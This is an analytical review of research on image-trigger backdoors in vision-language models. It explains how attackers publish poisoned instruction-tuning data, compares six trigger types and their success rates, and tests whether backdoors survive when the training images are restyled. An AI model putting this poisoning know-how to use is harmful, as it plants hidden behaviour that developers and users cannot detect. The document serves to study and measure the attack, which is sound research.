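# Cross-domain generalization of image-trigger backdoors in vision-language models

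## How an image backdoor is planted, and what a change of domain means

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a piece of text and answers in text, for example by captioning a photograph or answering a question about it. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model during training and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. In a VLM, the trigger can be a mark on the image. The model describes a ski slope correctly unless the mark is present, in which case it gives an answer that the attacker chose. Image backdoors are older than VLMs. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a classifier of US road signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when the stop sign carried a small sticker, such as a yellow Post-it note. The classifier lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary signs.

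An attacker usually cannot choose which pictures the user will later show the model. A mark learned on photographs may turn up on a painting or an X-ray, and it may not work there. In *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, Liang, Liang and colleagues point out that most backdoor research has skipped this problem by drawing training and test images from similar sources. Their paper, from the 2025 CVPR computer-vision conference, is the most direct study of the question.

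### The parts of the model, and what tuning changes

*BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, divides a typical VLM into three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a large language model. The vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, and the connector converts those features into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then processes the converted features together with the user's text and produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

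*Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-Of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists the main connector designs: MiniGPT-4 uses a single linear layer, BLIP-2 uses a trainable adapter called a Q-Former, and Flamingo uses cross-attention layers that merge visual features into the language model. OpenFlamingo, the open-source model that Liang and colleagues used for most of their experiments, follows the Flamingo design. Its encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and its language model, MPT-1B, has about a billion parameters.

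Instruction tuning trains a model further on examples that each contain an image, a question and the desired answer. Each step adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the tokens of that answer. Training need not update every part of the model. According to *BackdoorVLM*, a common practice is to update the language model and the connector but not the encoder. Liang and colleagues tune the layers that fuse image and text.

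The attack's success seems to depend on how much of the model the tuning can change. OpenFlamingo has 1.047 billion trainable parameters in this setup. *Supplementary Material of “Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift”* also covers LLaVA, another open model, with only 0.003 billion trainable parameters, and no attack on it worked on more than 3.2% of images. But LLaVA can be vulnerable under other conditions. *BackdoorVLM* reports that a patch made LLaVA-1.5 refuse to answer in 99.3% of cases after its language model and connector were tuned with 5% of the examples poisoned. The figure was 99.5% with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights in place of the full ones, so light tuning is not a dependable protection.

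### One poisoned example, from training to use

Anyone can publish an instruction-tuning dataset, so an attacker can plant a backdoor by publishing a poisoned one. In one example from the supplementary material, the question is an ordinary request to describe a photograph of skiers, and the answer is a caption about people skiing or resting on snowy slopes. The attacker pastes a 16-by-16-pixel square of random noise somewhere on the photograph and changes the answer to "A banana is placed unexpectedly on the ground," but leaves the question alone. The attacker alters a few per cent of the dataset this way, using different photographs and differently worded banana captions, and leaves the rest untouched.

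A developer then tunes a model on the whole set. Training reduces the error on the clean examples by teaching the model to describe what is in the picture. This does not help with the poisoned examples, since nothing about a ski slope predicts a banana. All of the poisoned images and none of the clean ones contain the noise square, so training strengthens the link from the square to the banana caption. When someone later gives the model a new photograph with the square on it, the model describes a banana. Without the square, the same photograph gets a normal caption.

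The target word "banana" is a harmless stand-in. The supplementary material reports tests with "chair", "drugs", "bomb" and "weapon" as well, and the success rate on the COCO photo collection was between 96.3% and 96.8% for all five words.

Liang and colleagues write the attacker's training objective as a weighted sum:

$$\theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\lambda\sum_{(q,x,y)\in D_c}L\big(f_\theta(q,x),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\sum_{(\hat q,\hat x,y^{p})\in D_p}L\big(f_\theta(\hat q,\hat x),\,y^{p}\big)\Big]$$

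Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. $D_c$ is the set of clean examples, each with a question $q$, an image $x$ and a correct answer $y$. $D_p$ is the set of poisoned examples, where a hat marks an input the attacker may have altered and $y^p$ is the attacker's answer. The loss $L$ increases as the model assigns less probability to the answer in the example, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the clean examples relative to the poisoned ones.

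An attacker who only supplies data cannot control $\lambda$ and can choose only the trigger, the captions and the number of poisoned examples. The developer's training code weights every example equally, which corresponds to $\lambda = 1/2$. *BackdoorVLM* puts its weight on the poisoned term alone, so equal weighting there corresponds to a weight of 1. An earlier version of the study, *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), adds the two sums without weights.

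Someone who runs the training has more options, and experiments by Lyu and colleagues show how strongly the two terms can conflict. They trained on 3,000 clean image-text pairs and 3,000 poisoned copies. When they simply added the two terms, the attacker's phrase appeared in the output for 99.9% of triggered images but also for 62.7% of clean ones, which would immediately expose the backdoor. A penalty for departing from the original model's outputs on clean images reduced both figures to zero, removing the backdoor itself. When they instead reweighted the two terms during training to favour whichever kind of example the model was handling worse, the phrase appeared for 99.9% of triggered images and no clean ones, with some loss of caption quality.

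### Poisoning rate, attack success rate and CIDEr

The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that carry the trigger and the attacker's answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that produce the attacker's answer. In the banana experiments, Liang and colleagues count an output as a success if it mentions a banana. When OpenFlamingo was poisoned using the noise square and tested on COCO photographs, the ASR rose from 0.66% at a poisoning rate of 0.1% to 24% at 0.5%, 75% at 1% and 99.5% at 5%.

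The attack behind that lowest figure probably failed completely. COCO contains pictures of real bananas, and a correct caption for one counts as a successful attack. At the 0.1% rate, four of the six image attacks score between 0.66% and 0.76% on COCO, but 0.1% or less on Flickr30K, another photo collection. An ASR below 1% on COCO is therefore best read as zero. *BackdoorVLM* handles this better by reporting the ASR with and without the trigger.

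CIDEr measures performance on clean images by scoring how closely a generated caption matches captions that people wrote for the same image. Shared phrases count for more if they are rare across the collection, and scores can exceed 100. Liang and colleagues label their CIDEr columns "ACC(%)", but the numbers are not percentages of correct captions. CIDEr is also sensitive to caption style. In the *BackdoorVLM* experiments, tuning raised Qwen2.5-VL's CIDEr score from 37.6 to roughly 138, while its score on answering questions about images fell from 83.1 to 81.7. The model had learned the format of COCO captions rather than getting better at understanding images. CIDEr is good for comparing models tuned in much the same way, and most comparisons in the domain-shift study are of that kind.

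### Three families of trigger and six attacks

Liang and colleagues sort triggers by what the pattern depends on. A static trigger is a fixed pattern that depends on neither the image nor the model. Applying it to an image $x$ gives $x\odot(1-m)+\tau\odot m$, where the mask $m$ selects some pixels of $x$ and the pattern $\tau$ replaces them. A content-aware trigger is a transformation $g(x)$ computed from the image. A model-adaptive trigger is a pattern optimized using a particular model, so that the model readily associates it with the target answer.

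Two image attacks represent each family. The settings below come from the supplementary material.

- **BadNets** (static) is the noise square from the example above, at a random position in each image. The name comes from the 2017 work on road signs.
- **Blended** (static) covers the whole picture with a faint layer of random noise. The result is 20% noise image and 80% original.
- **LowFrequency** (content-aware) adds a signal to the frequency components of the image, in a colour space that separates brightness from colour, so that the change is hard to see.
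- **WaNet** (content-aware) warps the picture slightly, as if someone had printed it on a rubber sheet and pulled. It adds no pattern at all.
- **InputAware** (model-adaptive) uses a second neural network that draws a different sparse pattern for every image and trains alongside the VLM.
- **DualKey** (model-adaptive) needs two triggers at once. One is a 16-pixel patch optimized with CLIP to resemble the sentence "This is a yellow banana", and the other is a special word added to the text. In the 2024 version of the study, Liang and colleagues give that word as "Consider" and place it at the start of the text.

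This sorting is imperfect. LowFrequency, as described, adds a disturbance of fixed size at a fixed position, which hardly depends on the image, and Liang and colleagues themselves later cite it as an example of a trigger independent of image and model. DualKey raises a different problem. Its success rate combines the effects of the patch and the word, so a high score is weak evidence about image triggers. In one of *BackdoorVLM*'s tests on LLaVA-1.5, a DualKey backdoor fired in 98.4% of cases with both triggers, 97.0% with the text trigger alone and 8.8% with the image trigger alone.

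InputAware, and WaNet in its full form, also require the attacker to intervene in training, so they assume a stronger attacker than one who only publishes a dataset. The table gives the ASR that Liang and colleagues measured for all six attacks on OpenFlamingo, using COCO, when the attacker's images and the test images are similar.

| Attack | Family | ASR at 1% poisoning | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
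| BadNets | Static | 75.2% | 99.5% | 97.6% |
| Blended | Static | 96.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| LowFrequency | Content-aware | 35.5% | 90.5% | 98.2% |
| WaNet | Content-aware | 0.7% | 70.2% | 83.3% |
| InputAware | Model-adaptive | 41.1% | 53.2% | 76.1% |
| DualKey | Model-adaptive | 32.0% | 76.7% | 99.8% |

The 5% entries for LowFrequency and WaNet may be swapped. The scores that the same paper later calculates from them are correct only if LowFrequency started at about 70% and WaNet at about 90%.

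### What counts as a change of domain

A domain is a kind of image, such as photographs, paintings or X-rays, with its own statistics, including typical colours and textures, how sharp the edges are, and which objects tend to appear together. Domain shift means that the attacker's training images and the user's test images come from different domains. Liang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows nothing about the distribution of the user's images. Lyu and colleagues start from the related problem that an attacker often has a finished model and some public data, but not the data its developers trained it on.

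The domain shift can go in either direction. An attacker may poison photographs and the user later shows the model a painting or a medical scan, or the attacker may poison paintings and the user later shows it photographs. In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues tune the model on pictures that an image generator has redrawn in another style, then test it on photographs from COCO and Flickr30K.

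A result for one direction of domain change need not hold for the reverse. If the poisoned images were paintings and the user submits photographs, the model probably knows photographs best, and its tendency to caption them correctly works against the trigger. If the poisoned images were photographs and the user submits an X-ray, the tendency to answer correctly may be weaker, but the trigger now sits on a background unlike any in the poisoned images. Only experiments can show which obstacle is larger.

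The road-sign work includes an early case of a backdoor that survived a change of images. Gu and colleagues retrained their backdoored US-sign network on Swedish signs, and the trigger reduced the new network's accuracy by 25% on average. But the retraining had adapted the network to the new signs, and a drop in accuracy is a much less specific effect than an answer chosen by the attacker.

A model that copes well with a new kind of image may not respond equally well to a trigger on it, because the two abilities come from different training. A VLM can describe unfamiliar pictures because its parts were trained at length on very large and varied collections. It learns its response to the trigger only from the poisoned examples, which are few and may all belong to one domain. Suppose they are all paintings. The rule "noise square means banana" and the narrower rule "noise square on a painted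 surface means banana" then give identical answers on every training example, and therefore the same loss. Nothing in the objective favours the broader rule, and the two rules give different answers only once the user supplies a photograph.

A change of domain can weaken a backdoor far more than it weakens ordinary captioning. Liang and colleagues tuned OpenFlamingo on data poisoned with BadNets at a 5% rate, once with the original images and once with versions redrawn in an expressionist style, and tested both models on COCO photographs. With the redrawn images, CIDEr on clean photographs fell modestly, from 89.1 to 83.0, while the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 99.5% to 7.7%.

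## The controlled test: tuning on restyled images, testing on photographs

The fall from 99.5% to 7.7% comes from an experiment in which Liang and colleagues tried to change only the style of the training images. They started with one set of captioned photographs, had an image generator redraw every picture, and kept the questions and answers. If they had instead poisoned a collection of captioned paintings and tested the model on photographs, a weaker backdoor could have had several causes, because paintings also differ from photographs in their subjects and people may caption them differently. The 2024 version of the study mentions related concerns about building a new dataset, such as duplicate images and uneven instructions.

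### Two redrawn copies of one dataset

The training photographs come from the captioning part of MIMIC-IT, a public collection of instruction-tuning examples. They were originally taken from COCO, which also supplies the main test photographs. A model tuned on the unmodified set is therefore tested on nearly the same kind of picture it was tuned on, and its success rate serves as the baseline.

The image generator is Stable Diffusion, which redraws a picture by adding random noise and then removing it step by step, guided by a text prompt. A strength setting between 0 and 1 controls how much noise it adds. The picture barely changes at low strength, and very little of the original remains near 1. Liang and colleagues chose 0.5, which generally preserves the layout of a scene but alters its colours, textures and small details. According to the supplementary material, they resized the pictures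 to a resolution such as 512 by 512 pixels for this step and then restored the original size.

The prompt for the first set, Expressionism, was "vibrant colors, simplified forms, expressive brushwork." The prompt for the second, Realism, was "cold color palette, muted colors, detailed, 8k". The name Realism is a little misleading, because the originals were already photographs and the prompt only mentions colour and detail.

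### From a poisoned set to a success rate

For each of the six image attacks and each style, the procedure is the same:

1. Put the trigger on 5% of the restyled pictures and replace their captions with banana captions. The other 95% are restyled too, but keep their normal captions.
2. Tune OpenFlamingo on the whole set for three passes through the data.
3. Put the trigger on ordinary photographs from COCO and Flickr30K, and have the model caption them.
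4. Count the share of captions that contain the word "banana".
5. Have the model caption the same kind of photographs without the trigger, and compute CIDEr.

The trigger goes onto pictures that Stable Diffusion has already redrawn, so the generator never alters it. This makes the comparison clean for BadNets, because its square of noise looks the same in training and testing and only the picture around it changes. The comparison is less clean for a trigger such as WaNet's warp, whose appearance depends on the picture it distorts.

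Liang and colleagues took the wording of the banana captions from 80 templates that researchers use to write CLIP prompts for ImageNet categories. Any caption that mentions a banana counts as a success, even if the rest of it describes the image accurately.

### How large is each shift?

Liang and colleagues measured the shift with CLIP, which can score how well a picture and a text match. They computed this similarity for every image-text pair in the original set and in each altered set, which gave one distribution of scores per set. They then compared the distributions using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves:

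$$D=\sup_{s}\,\big|F_{\text{original}}(s)-F_{\text{altered}}(s)\big|$$

Here $F(s)$ is the share of pairs with a similarity of $s$ or less. $D$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A value of 0.6 means that, at some similarity score, the two shares differ by 60 percentage points. For example, 20% of the original pairs and 80% of the restyled pairs might fall at or below that score.

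The two restyled sets score 0.604 and 0.597. The higher score is presumably for Realism, because Liang and colleagues give Realism the greatest value in the 2024 version. In the 2025 paper they call Realism the larger shift and use this to explain why some triggers did much worse after Realism training. For example, LowFrequency kept about three quarters of its original success after Expressionism training but about one hundredth after Realism training.

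A difference of 0.007 is far too small to support that explanation, and it may be due to chance. According to the supplementary material, the short and long versions of the dataset contain 40,000 rewritten answers in total, so each version probably has about 20,000 examples. If the image sets are also that size and we treat them as independent random samples, chance alone could move a KS value this large by about 0.008 in either direction.

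Other measurements from the same experiment don't show a clear difference in size either. The CIDEr figures in the table are averages over the six poisoned models, calculated from Liang and colleagues' published scores.

| Measurement | Original images | Expressionism | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS distance from the original set | 0 | 0.597 (presumably) | 0.604 (presumably) |
| Mean CIDEr, COCO | 88.7 | 83.2 | 82.9 |
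| Mean CIDEr, Flickr30K | 47.8 | 40.1 | 39.3 |
| BadNets ASR, COCO | 99.5% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| BadNets ASR, Flickr30K | 100.0% | 12.6% | 22.5% |

Tuning on either style reduced the models' captioning ability by nearly the same amount. BadNets worked better after Realism training than after Expressionism training, the opposite of what one would expect if Realism were simply the larger shift. The two styles are best treated as shifts of about equal size that differ in kind. For example, one may interfere with low-frequency patterns and the other with small patches, a difference that a single measure of shift size cannot capture.

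The KS measure also has a more basic problem. It compares how well images match their texts, rather than comparing the images themselves. If someone replaced every photograph with a painting of a different subject and wrote an equally fitting caption for each one, the distribution of similarity scores might hardly change, and $D$ would then be close to zero despite a complete change of domain. Conversely, $D$ can rise when the pictures stay the same. Liang and colleagues also made four sets in which they rewrote only the questions or the answers, and these score between 0.137 and 0.392.

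Part of the 0.6 could therefore come from captions that no longer fit their images. If Stable Diffusion smears a small dog into the background, a caption that mentions the dog becomes less accurate, which changes the similarity. The clean examples in the backdoor experiment would then teach captioning less reliably. $D$ is also unsigned, so it doesn't show whether restyling made the pairs match better or worse.

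Several of the triggers depend on fine texture, frequency content or small geometric distortions. CLIP similarity mostly measures what a picture shows, so it may miss the changes that matter most to those triggers. Comparing image features directly, or the energy at each spatial frequency, would probably be more informative. It would also help to compare the restyled sets with the test photographs, since the KS values only compare one training set with another. This makes little difference for COCO, because the original training images come from the same collection as the test photographs, but it could matter more for Flickr30K, which is a separate collection.

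### The generalization score

Liang and colleagues summarize how well a backdoor survives the change of style with a score they call ASR-G:

$$\text{ASR-G}=\min\left[1+\frac{\text{ASR}_{D_k}-\text{ASR}_{D_t}}{\max(\text{ASR}_{D_k},\text{ASR}_{D_t})},\;1\right]$$

They define $\text{ASR}_{D_k}$ and $\text{ASR}_{D_t}$ as the success rates on the attacker's and the user's datasets. Taken literally, this definition produces the wrong scores. For example, the BadNets model they tuned on Expressionism images has a success rate of 7.68% on the user's photographs. Its success rate on the attacker's Expressionism images is unpublished, but suppose it is 95%. The fraction is $(95-7.68)/95$, or about 0.92. Adding 1 gives 1.92, which the formula caps at 1, a perfect score for a backdoor that has almost stopped working. Any success rate of 7.68% or more on the attacker's images gives the same score. Under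 this reading, a backdoor scores below 1 only if it works better on the user's images than on the attacker's.

The published scores follow from a different reading. Both success rates come from the same ordinary test photographs, but from two different models. $\text{ASR}_{D_k}$ is the rate after tuning on restyled images, and $\text{ASR}_{D_t}$ is the rate after tuning on the original images. Liang and colleagues use $\text{ASR}_{D_t}$ in this second sense when they report their baseline results. Write $r$ for the rate after restyled training and $o$ for the rate after original training. If $r$ is smaller than $o$, then

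$$1+\frac{r-o}{o}=\frac{r}{o}$$

ASR-G is therefore the share of the original success rate that remains, and it equals 1 whenever $r \geq o$. For BadNets on COCO after Expressionism training, $7.68/99.52=0.077$, which rounds to the published 0.08. On Flickr30K, $12.60/100=0.126$, published as 0.13.

The 2024 version used the same fraction without adding 1 or capping the result, so scores could run from −1 to 1. BadNets scored −0.92 in that version. The newer formula's cap hides improvements. DualKey's success rate on COCO rose from 76.7% to 97.4% after Expressionism training, which the old formula scored as 0.21. The new one scores it as 1.00, the same as a trigger whose success rate did not change.

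A more serious weakness is that ASR-G can be high when both success rates are low. StyleBkd, a text attack that rewrites the user's question in Shakespearean English, succeeded on only 23.5% of Flickr30K examples after Liang and colleagues tuned the model on shortened questions. Its ASR-G was still 0.93, which implies an original success rate of about 25%. The attack was weak both before and after the change, so its high ASR-G doesn't mean it poses much danger to users.

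The same table appears to contain an error. After tuning on lengthened questions, StyleBkd succeeded on 13.4% of examples, but its ASR-G is listed as 0.01. With an original rate of about 25%, the score should be about 0.53.

ASR-G is meaningless when success rates are very low. WaNet's 0.7% on COCO at a 1% poisoning rate is best read as zero. If restyled training at that rate also produced 0.7%, ASR-G would be a perfect 1.00, even though neither model had a backdoor. Correcting each success rate by subtracting how often the model mentions bananas without a trigger would solve this problem.

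Any error in the baseline also makes the score wrong, and the baselines for LowFrequency and WaNet may have been swapped. LowFrequency's published ASR-G on COCO after Expressionism training is 0.73, but it should be 0.57 if the attack's baseline success rate was actually 90.5%. The two success rates are therefore more useful than their ratio, and it helps to check both before relying on an ASR-G value.

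### Limits of the design

ASR-G compares two models, so it cannot distinguish two ways an attack might fail. The model may never have learned the trigger on restyled pictures, or it may have learned the trigger there but not respond to it on photographs. Only the second is a failure to generalize. Measuring the success rate on restyled test pictures that contain the trigger would show which happened. For BadNets, the supplementary material instead shows heatmaps of the image regions that influence the model. Liang and colleagues conclude from these that the trigger works on restyled pictures and fails on photographs. That is plausible, but a few selected heatmaps are much weaker evidence than a success rate. For the attacks with the lowest scores, such as WaNet, the model may barely have learned the backdoor.

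The experiment also tests only one direction, from restyled training images to photographs. Its results do not cover an attacker who poisons photographs, which are easy to get, to affect a model that people will use on drawings or medical scans.

Stable Diffusion produced both the Expressionism and the Realism images at the same strength. It may leave subtle marks on any picture it processes, such as smoother surfaces or slightly altered edges, whatever the prompt. The vision-language model might then learn to connect the trigger with the banana caption only when those marks are present. If so, part of the drop would have little to do with either style. A control set made with a neutral prompt and a strength close to zero could test this, but Liang and colleagues report no such control. They acknowledge that their findings depend on using a diffusion model to change the domain, and they added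 a small test with corrupted images for this reason.

Restyling at medium strength also leaves most of the content unchanged. A redrawn photograph of a ski slope still shows a ski slope and has much the same caption. Moving from photographs to X-rays also changes the objects, the questions and the vocabulary of the answers. The experiment isolates style well, but style is only part of what usually changes between domains.

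In the main experiment, the developer's tuning set contains no ordinary photographs. This condition is severe and probably unusual, since developers often combine data from several sources. Liang and colleagues separately tested mixtures of restyled and original images. The published tables contain a single figure for each setting and no error ranges, but these tests also give some idea of how much the results vary between training runs.

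DualKey's success rate on COCO rose and fell erratically as the share of Realism images in the mixture increased. It was 29% at a 20% share, 17% at 60%, 91% at 80%, 60% at 90%, 1% at 98% and 40% at 100%. There is no obvious reason why a gradual change in the training images would cause such swings, so much of the movement is probably variation between runs, although DualKey may be less stable than the other attacks.

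Variation in the choice of test photographs is a much smaller concern. In the main results for restyled training, every COCO success rate is a multiple of 0.02% and every Flickr30K rate is a multiple of 0.1%, which suggests 5,000 and 1,000 test photographs respectively. At those sample sizes, the 95% margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points for BadNets' 7.7% success rate on COCO and about 2 points for its 12.6% on Flickr30K.

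These margins apply to one trained model and do not cover how results would vary if the training were repeated with a different random order of examples. BadNets' collapse is too large to attribute to such variation with any confidence, and it happened in both of the models that Liang and colleagues tuned on restyled images. But the gap between its 7.7% after Expressionism training and 14.3% after Realism training could easily disappear or reverse in a second run.

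## Which triggers survived the change of style

Blended, which adds faint noise over the whole picture, was the only one of the six image attacks that worked almost perfectly after training on either style. WaNet, which warps the picture slightly, stopped working after both, and BadNets nearly did. The other three did much worse after one style than after the other. The table gives the ASR on COCO photographs at a 5% poisoning rate. The figures for original training come from the 2024 version of the study by Liang and colleagues, and the figures for restyled training are the same in both versions.

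| Attack | Family | Original images | Expressionism | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Static | 99.52% | 7.68% | 14.32% |
| Blended | Static | 99.82% | 99.20% | 98.42% |
| LowFrequency | Content-aware | 90.52% | 51.48% | 1.00% |
| WaNet | Content-aware | 70.22% | 0.84% | 0.86% |
| InputAware | Model-adaptive | 53.20% | 32.70% | 7.50% |
| DualKey | Model-adaptive | 76.72% | 97.36% | 39.94% |

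The results on Flickr30K mostly agree with those on COCO. Blended succeeded on 98.7% of Flickr30K photographs after Expressionism training and 96.9% after Realism training, while WaNet succeeded on 0.2% and 0.5%. InputAware is the exception. Its original success rates were similar, at 53.2% on COCO and 48.4% on Flickr30K, but after Expressionism training it succeeded on 32.7% of COCO photographs and only 7.9% of Flickr30K ones. Liang and colleagues average the two scores into a single ASR-G of 0.39, which doesn't represent the result on either collection.

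Captioning suffered much less than most of the backdoors did. The six models' CIDEr scores on clean COCO photographs fell by 1% to 9%. After Expressionism training, all six scored between 82.6 and 83.7, while their attack success rates ranged from 0.8% to 99.2%. A developer who checked only the captions of clean photographs could not have told the model with a working Blended backdoor from the one whose WaNet backdoor had failed.

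These percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because an untuned model can already write captions but has no backdoor. Liang and colleagues report a CIDEr score of about 74 on COCO for OpenFlamingo before tuning. The poisoned models averaged 88.7 after tuning on original images and 83.2 after tuning on Expressionism images, so restyling removed about 37% of the gain from tuning. BadNets' 92% loss in success rate is still far larger, but it is fairer to compare it with 37% than with 7%.

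LowFrequency's published ASR-G after Expressionism training is 0.73 on both COCO and Flickr30K, but its success rates give 0.57 and 0.63. Dividing by WaNet's original rates instead (70.22% and 81.30%) gives 0.73 on both. Either the table swaps the two attacks' baselines, or someone calculated the score from the wrong row.

The wrong row is the more likely explanation. If the baselines had been swapped, WaNet would have succeeded on 90.5% of COCO photographs at a 5% poisoning rate and on fewer, 83.3%, at 10%. LowFrequency also stayed above 90% when 60% of the training images were restyled, which would be odd if it had reached only 70% with none restyled. WaNet's results with mixed images are weak evidence for a swap, since it reached 83% and 88% when a fifth of the images were restyled. On balance, the printed baselines are probably right, and LowFrequency lost more under Expressionism than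 its score implies.

### Putting some ordinary photographs back

BadNets and Blended are both static triggers, but only one survived the change of style. To find out why, Liang and colleagues trained more models on mixes of restyled pictures and original photographs. Restyled pictures made up 20%, 60%, 80%, 90% or 98% of each set.

BadNets still worked when original photographs made up only 2% of the set, but its success rate fell sharply when there were none. On COCO photographs, the rate fell from 87.6% to 7.7% in the Expressionism mixture and from 44.5% to 14.3% in the Realism mixture. On Flickr30K, it fell from 98.3% to 12.6% in the Expressionism mixture and from 68.1% to 22.5% in the Realism mixture.

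The model is unlikely to have learned the trigger from those few original photographs alone, without help from the restyled pictures. *VL-Trojan* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, poisoned 116 examples of the same captioning data and gave this as 0.5% of the set. The whole set therefore has about 23,200 examples, and 2% of it is 464 photographs. If the poison was evenly distributed, about 23 of those photographs carried the trigger, or 0.1% of the set. At that poisoning rate with original images only, BadNets had a success rate of 0.66% on COCO and zero on Flickr30K, which means there was no backdoor. *VL-Trojan* reports the same 0.66% on COCO at a rate of 0.25%, or 58 poisoned pictures.

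The same calculation works for the mixtures with 80% and 90% restyled pictures, because the share of poisoned originals in each matches a poisoning rate that Liang and colleagues tested on original images. In the table below, "alone" means the ASR on COCO at that rate when every training image was an original. The mixtures also contain poisoned restyled pictures, which bring the total poisoning rate to 5%.

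| Restyled share of the set | Poisoned originals, as a share of the set | BadNets alone | BadNets, Expressionism mixture | BadNets, Realism mixture | LowFrequency alone | LowFrequency, Expressionism mixture | LowFrequency, Realism mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 75.2% | 98.6% | 91.3% | 35.5% | 90.8% | 82.3% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 92.6% | 85.9% | 0.8% | 90.1% | 76.7% |
| 98% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 87.6% | 44.5% | 0.7% | 76.7% | 66.9% |
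| 100% | 0% | – | 7.7% | 14.3% | – | 51.5% | 1.0% |

LowFrequency provides even better evidence than BadNets. Poisoning 0.5% of the original images, about 116 pictures, produced no LowFrequency backdoor. The mixtures with the same number of poisoned originals reached 90.1% and 76.7%.

The most plausible inference is that the model learned the trigger mainly from the poisoned restyled pictures, and that 23 poisoned photographs were enough to make the response carry over to photographs. This is consistent with the earlier point about narrow and broad rules, because a rule limited to restyled pictures would not account for those photographs.

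Liang and colleagues do not make this calculation, and it depends on how they divided the poison between the two kinds of image, which they don't specify. They are unlikely to have put the trigger on all 464 original photographs. That would be a 2% rate, high enough to plant a BadNets backdoor without restyled pictures, but the model would have had no ordinary photograph with an ordinary caption to learn from. It would probably have described bananas in clean photographs too, and caption quality would have dropped sharply. Instead, CIDEr on COCO was 85.4 in both of the 98% mixtures, slightly higher than with no originals. A milder imbalance is still possible.

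The "alone" figures are also an imperfect comparison. In the mixture, about one original photograph in 20 carried the trigger. In the all-original set with a 0.1% rate, only one in 1,000 did, so far more clean photographs were training the model to give normal captions. Twenty-three poisoned photographs might have more effect among 441 clean ones than among 23,000. A direct test would keep the 98% mixture but poison only the 23 original photographs, leaving every restyled picture clean. If the backdoor still worked, the inference would be wrong.

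The number of poisoned examples probably matters as well as the rate. When Liang and colleagues trained on a much larger and more varied set of 350,000 examples, BadNets succeeded on 81% of COCO photographs at a poisoning rate of only 0.2%. That rate amounts to 700 poisoned examples, about 30 times as many as in the 0.1% experiment, so the two results don't contradict each other.

WaNet behaved differently in the mixtures. Its success on COCO fell from 83% with 20% Expressionism images to 45% at 60%, 11% at 80%, 3% at 90% and 1% at 98%. The decline under Realism was similar. Including a few original photographs did not restore its success, so the model probably learned little about the warp from the restyled pictures. Even on original images, WaNet needed a higher poisoning rate than the other triggers, and a 1% rate had no effect. If warped restyled pictures are even slightly harder to learn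 from, that could keep WaNet below the poisoning threshold.

Liang and colleagues conclude from the mixtures that the BadNets pattern itself is not the problem. That seems right, since the same square works very well on photographs when the training set includes a few poisoned ones. As further evidence that Realism is the larger shift, they note that BadNets did worse with 90% Realism images (85.9%) than with 98% Expressionism images (87.6%), but a gap of under two points between single training runs cannot support the claim. The comparison at 98% is better evidence, with 44.5% for Realism and 87.6% for Expressionism, although the order reverses at 100%.

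If the poison in the mixing experiment was evenly distributed, the attacker had poisoned some of the ordinary photographs. An attacker who has only restyled pictures cannot do this. If a developer combines such an attacker's dataset with clean photographs from elsewhere, every ordinary photograph in training has a normal caption and none carries the square. The mixing experiment does not cover that case, which may be more common in practice. These results therefore do not show that BadNets is dangerous whenever a developer's data contains some ordinary photographs.

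The published tables for this experiment also contain some doubtful entries. For the mixture with 20% Expressionism images, the 2025 supplement gives COCO success rates of 99.52% for BadNets and 90.52% for LowFrequency, exactly the rates with no restyled images. The 2024 version has 98.20% and 94.24% instead, while the Flickr30K figures are identical in both versions. The rates for 20% Realism images also match the baselines, apart from rounding. Someone probably copied the baselines into the wrong column. Other entries cannot be simple counts, such as BadNets' 92.63% in the 90% Expressionism mixture, which would be 4,631.5 successes out of 5,000 photographs. None of this affects the large drop between 98% and 100%, but small differences within these tables deserve little weight.

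### How much do the results vary between runs?

DualKey's erratic success rates in the Realism mixtures suggest that a single run can be unreliable. In the Expressionism mixtures, its success rate on COCO was 76.7% with no restyled images and 1.2% when 20% of the images were restyled. It then rose with each larger share of restyled images, to 30%, 56%, 64% and, when 98% were restyled, 99%. If this rise meant that Expressionism images help DualKey, the first fifth would have had to destroy the backdoor before the rest gradually restored it.

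These swings reflect differences between the trained models rather than the choice of test photographs. DualKey's success rates on Flickr30K rose and fell with those on COCO, although the two differed by up to 22 points. The model that scored 91.2% on COCO scored 95.2% on Flickr30K, and the one that scored 1.2% in the 98% Realism mixture scored 0.8%. The differences between models probably come from chance events in training or in optimizing the patch, but without repeated runs, these can't be separated from a real effect of the mixture.

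This undermines Liang and colleagues' explanation of DualKey's main results. DualKey's success rate was 97.4% after Expressionism training and 39.9% after Realism training. They suggest that its optimized patch carries over less well to Realism because that style is further from the original images. But the success rate also moved by 74 points between two neighbouring Realism mixtures, so style isn't needed to explain a 57-point difference between two single runs. DualKey's perfect ASR-G of 1.00 under Expressionism could also be luck.

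At the other extreme, all 13 Blended models (one trained on the original set, two on the fully restyled sets and ten on the mixtures) had COCO success rates between 97.8% and 99.9%. These are not repeats of one setting, but a trigger with large random swings would almost certainly have failed at least once. Blended's survival is the best-supported result in the experiment. BadNets also changed fairly smoothly up to 98% restyled data, which makes its collapse at 100% less likely to be an accident, especially as it happened in both styles.

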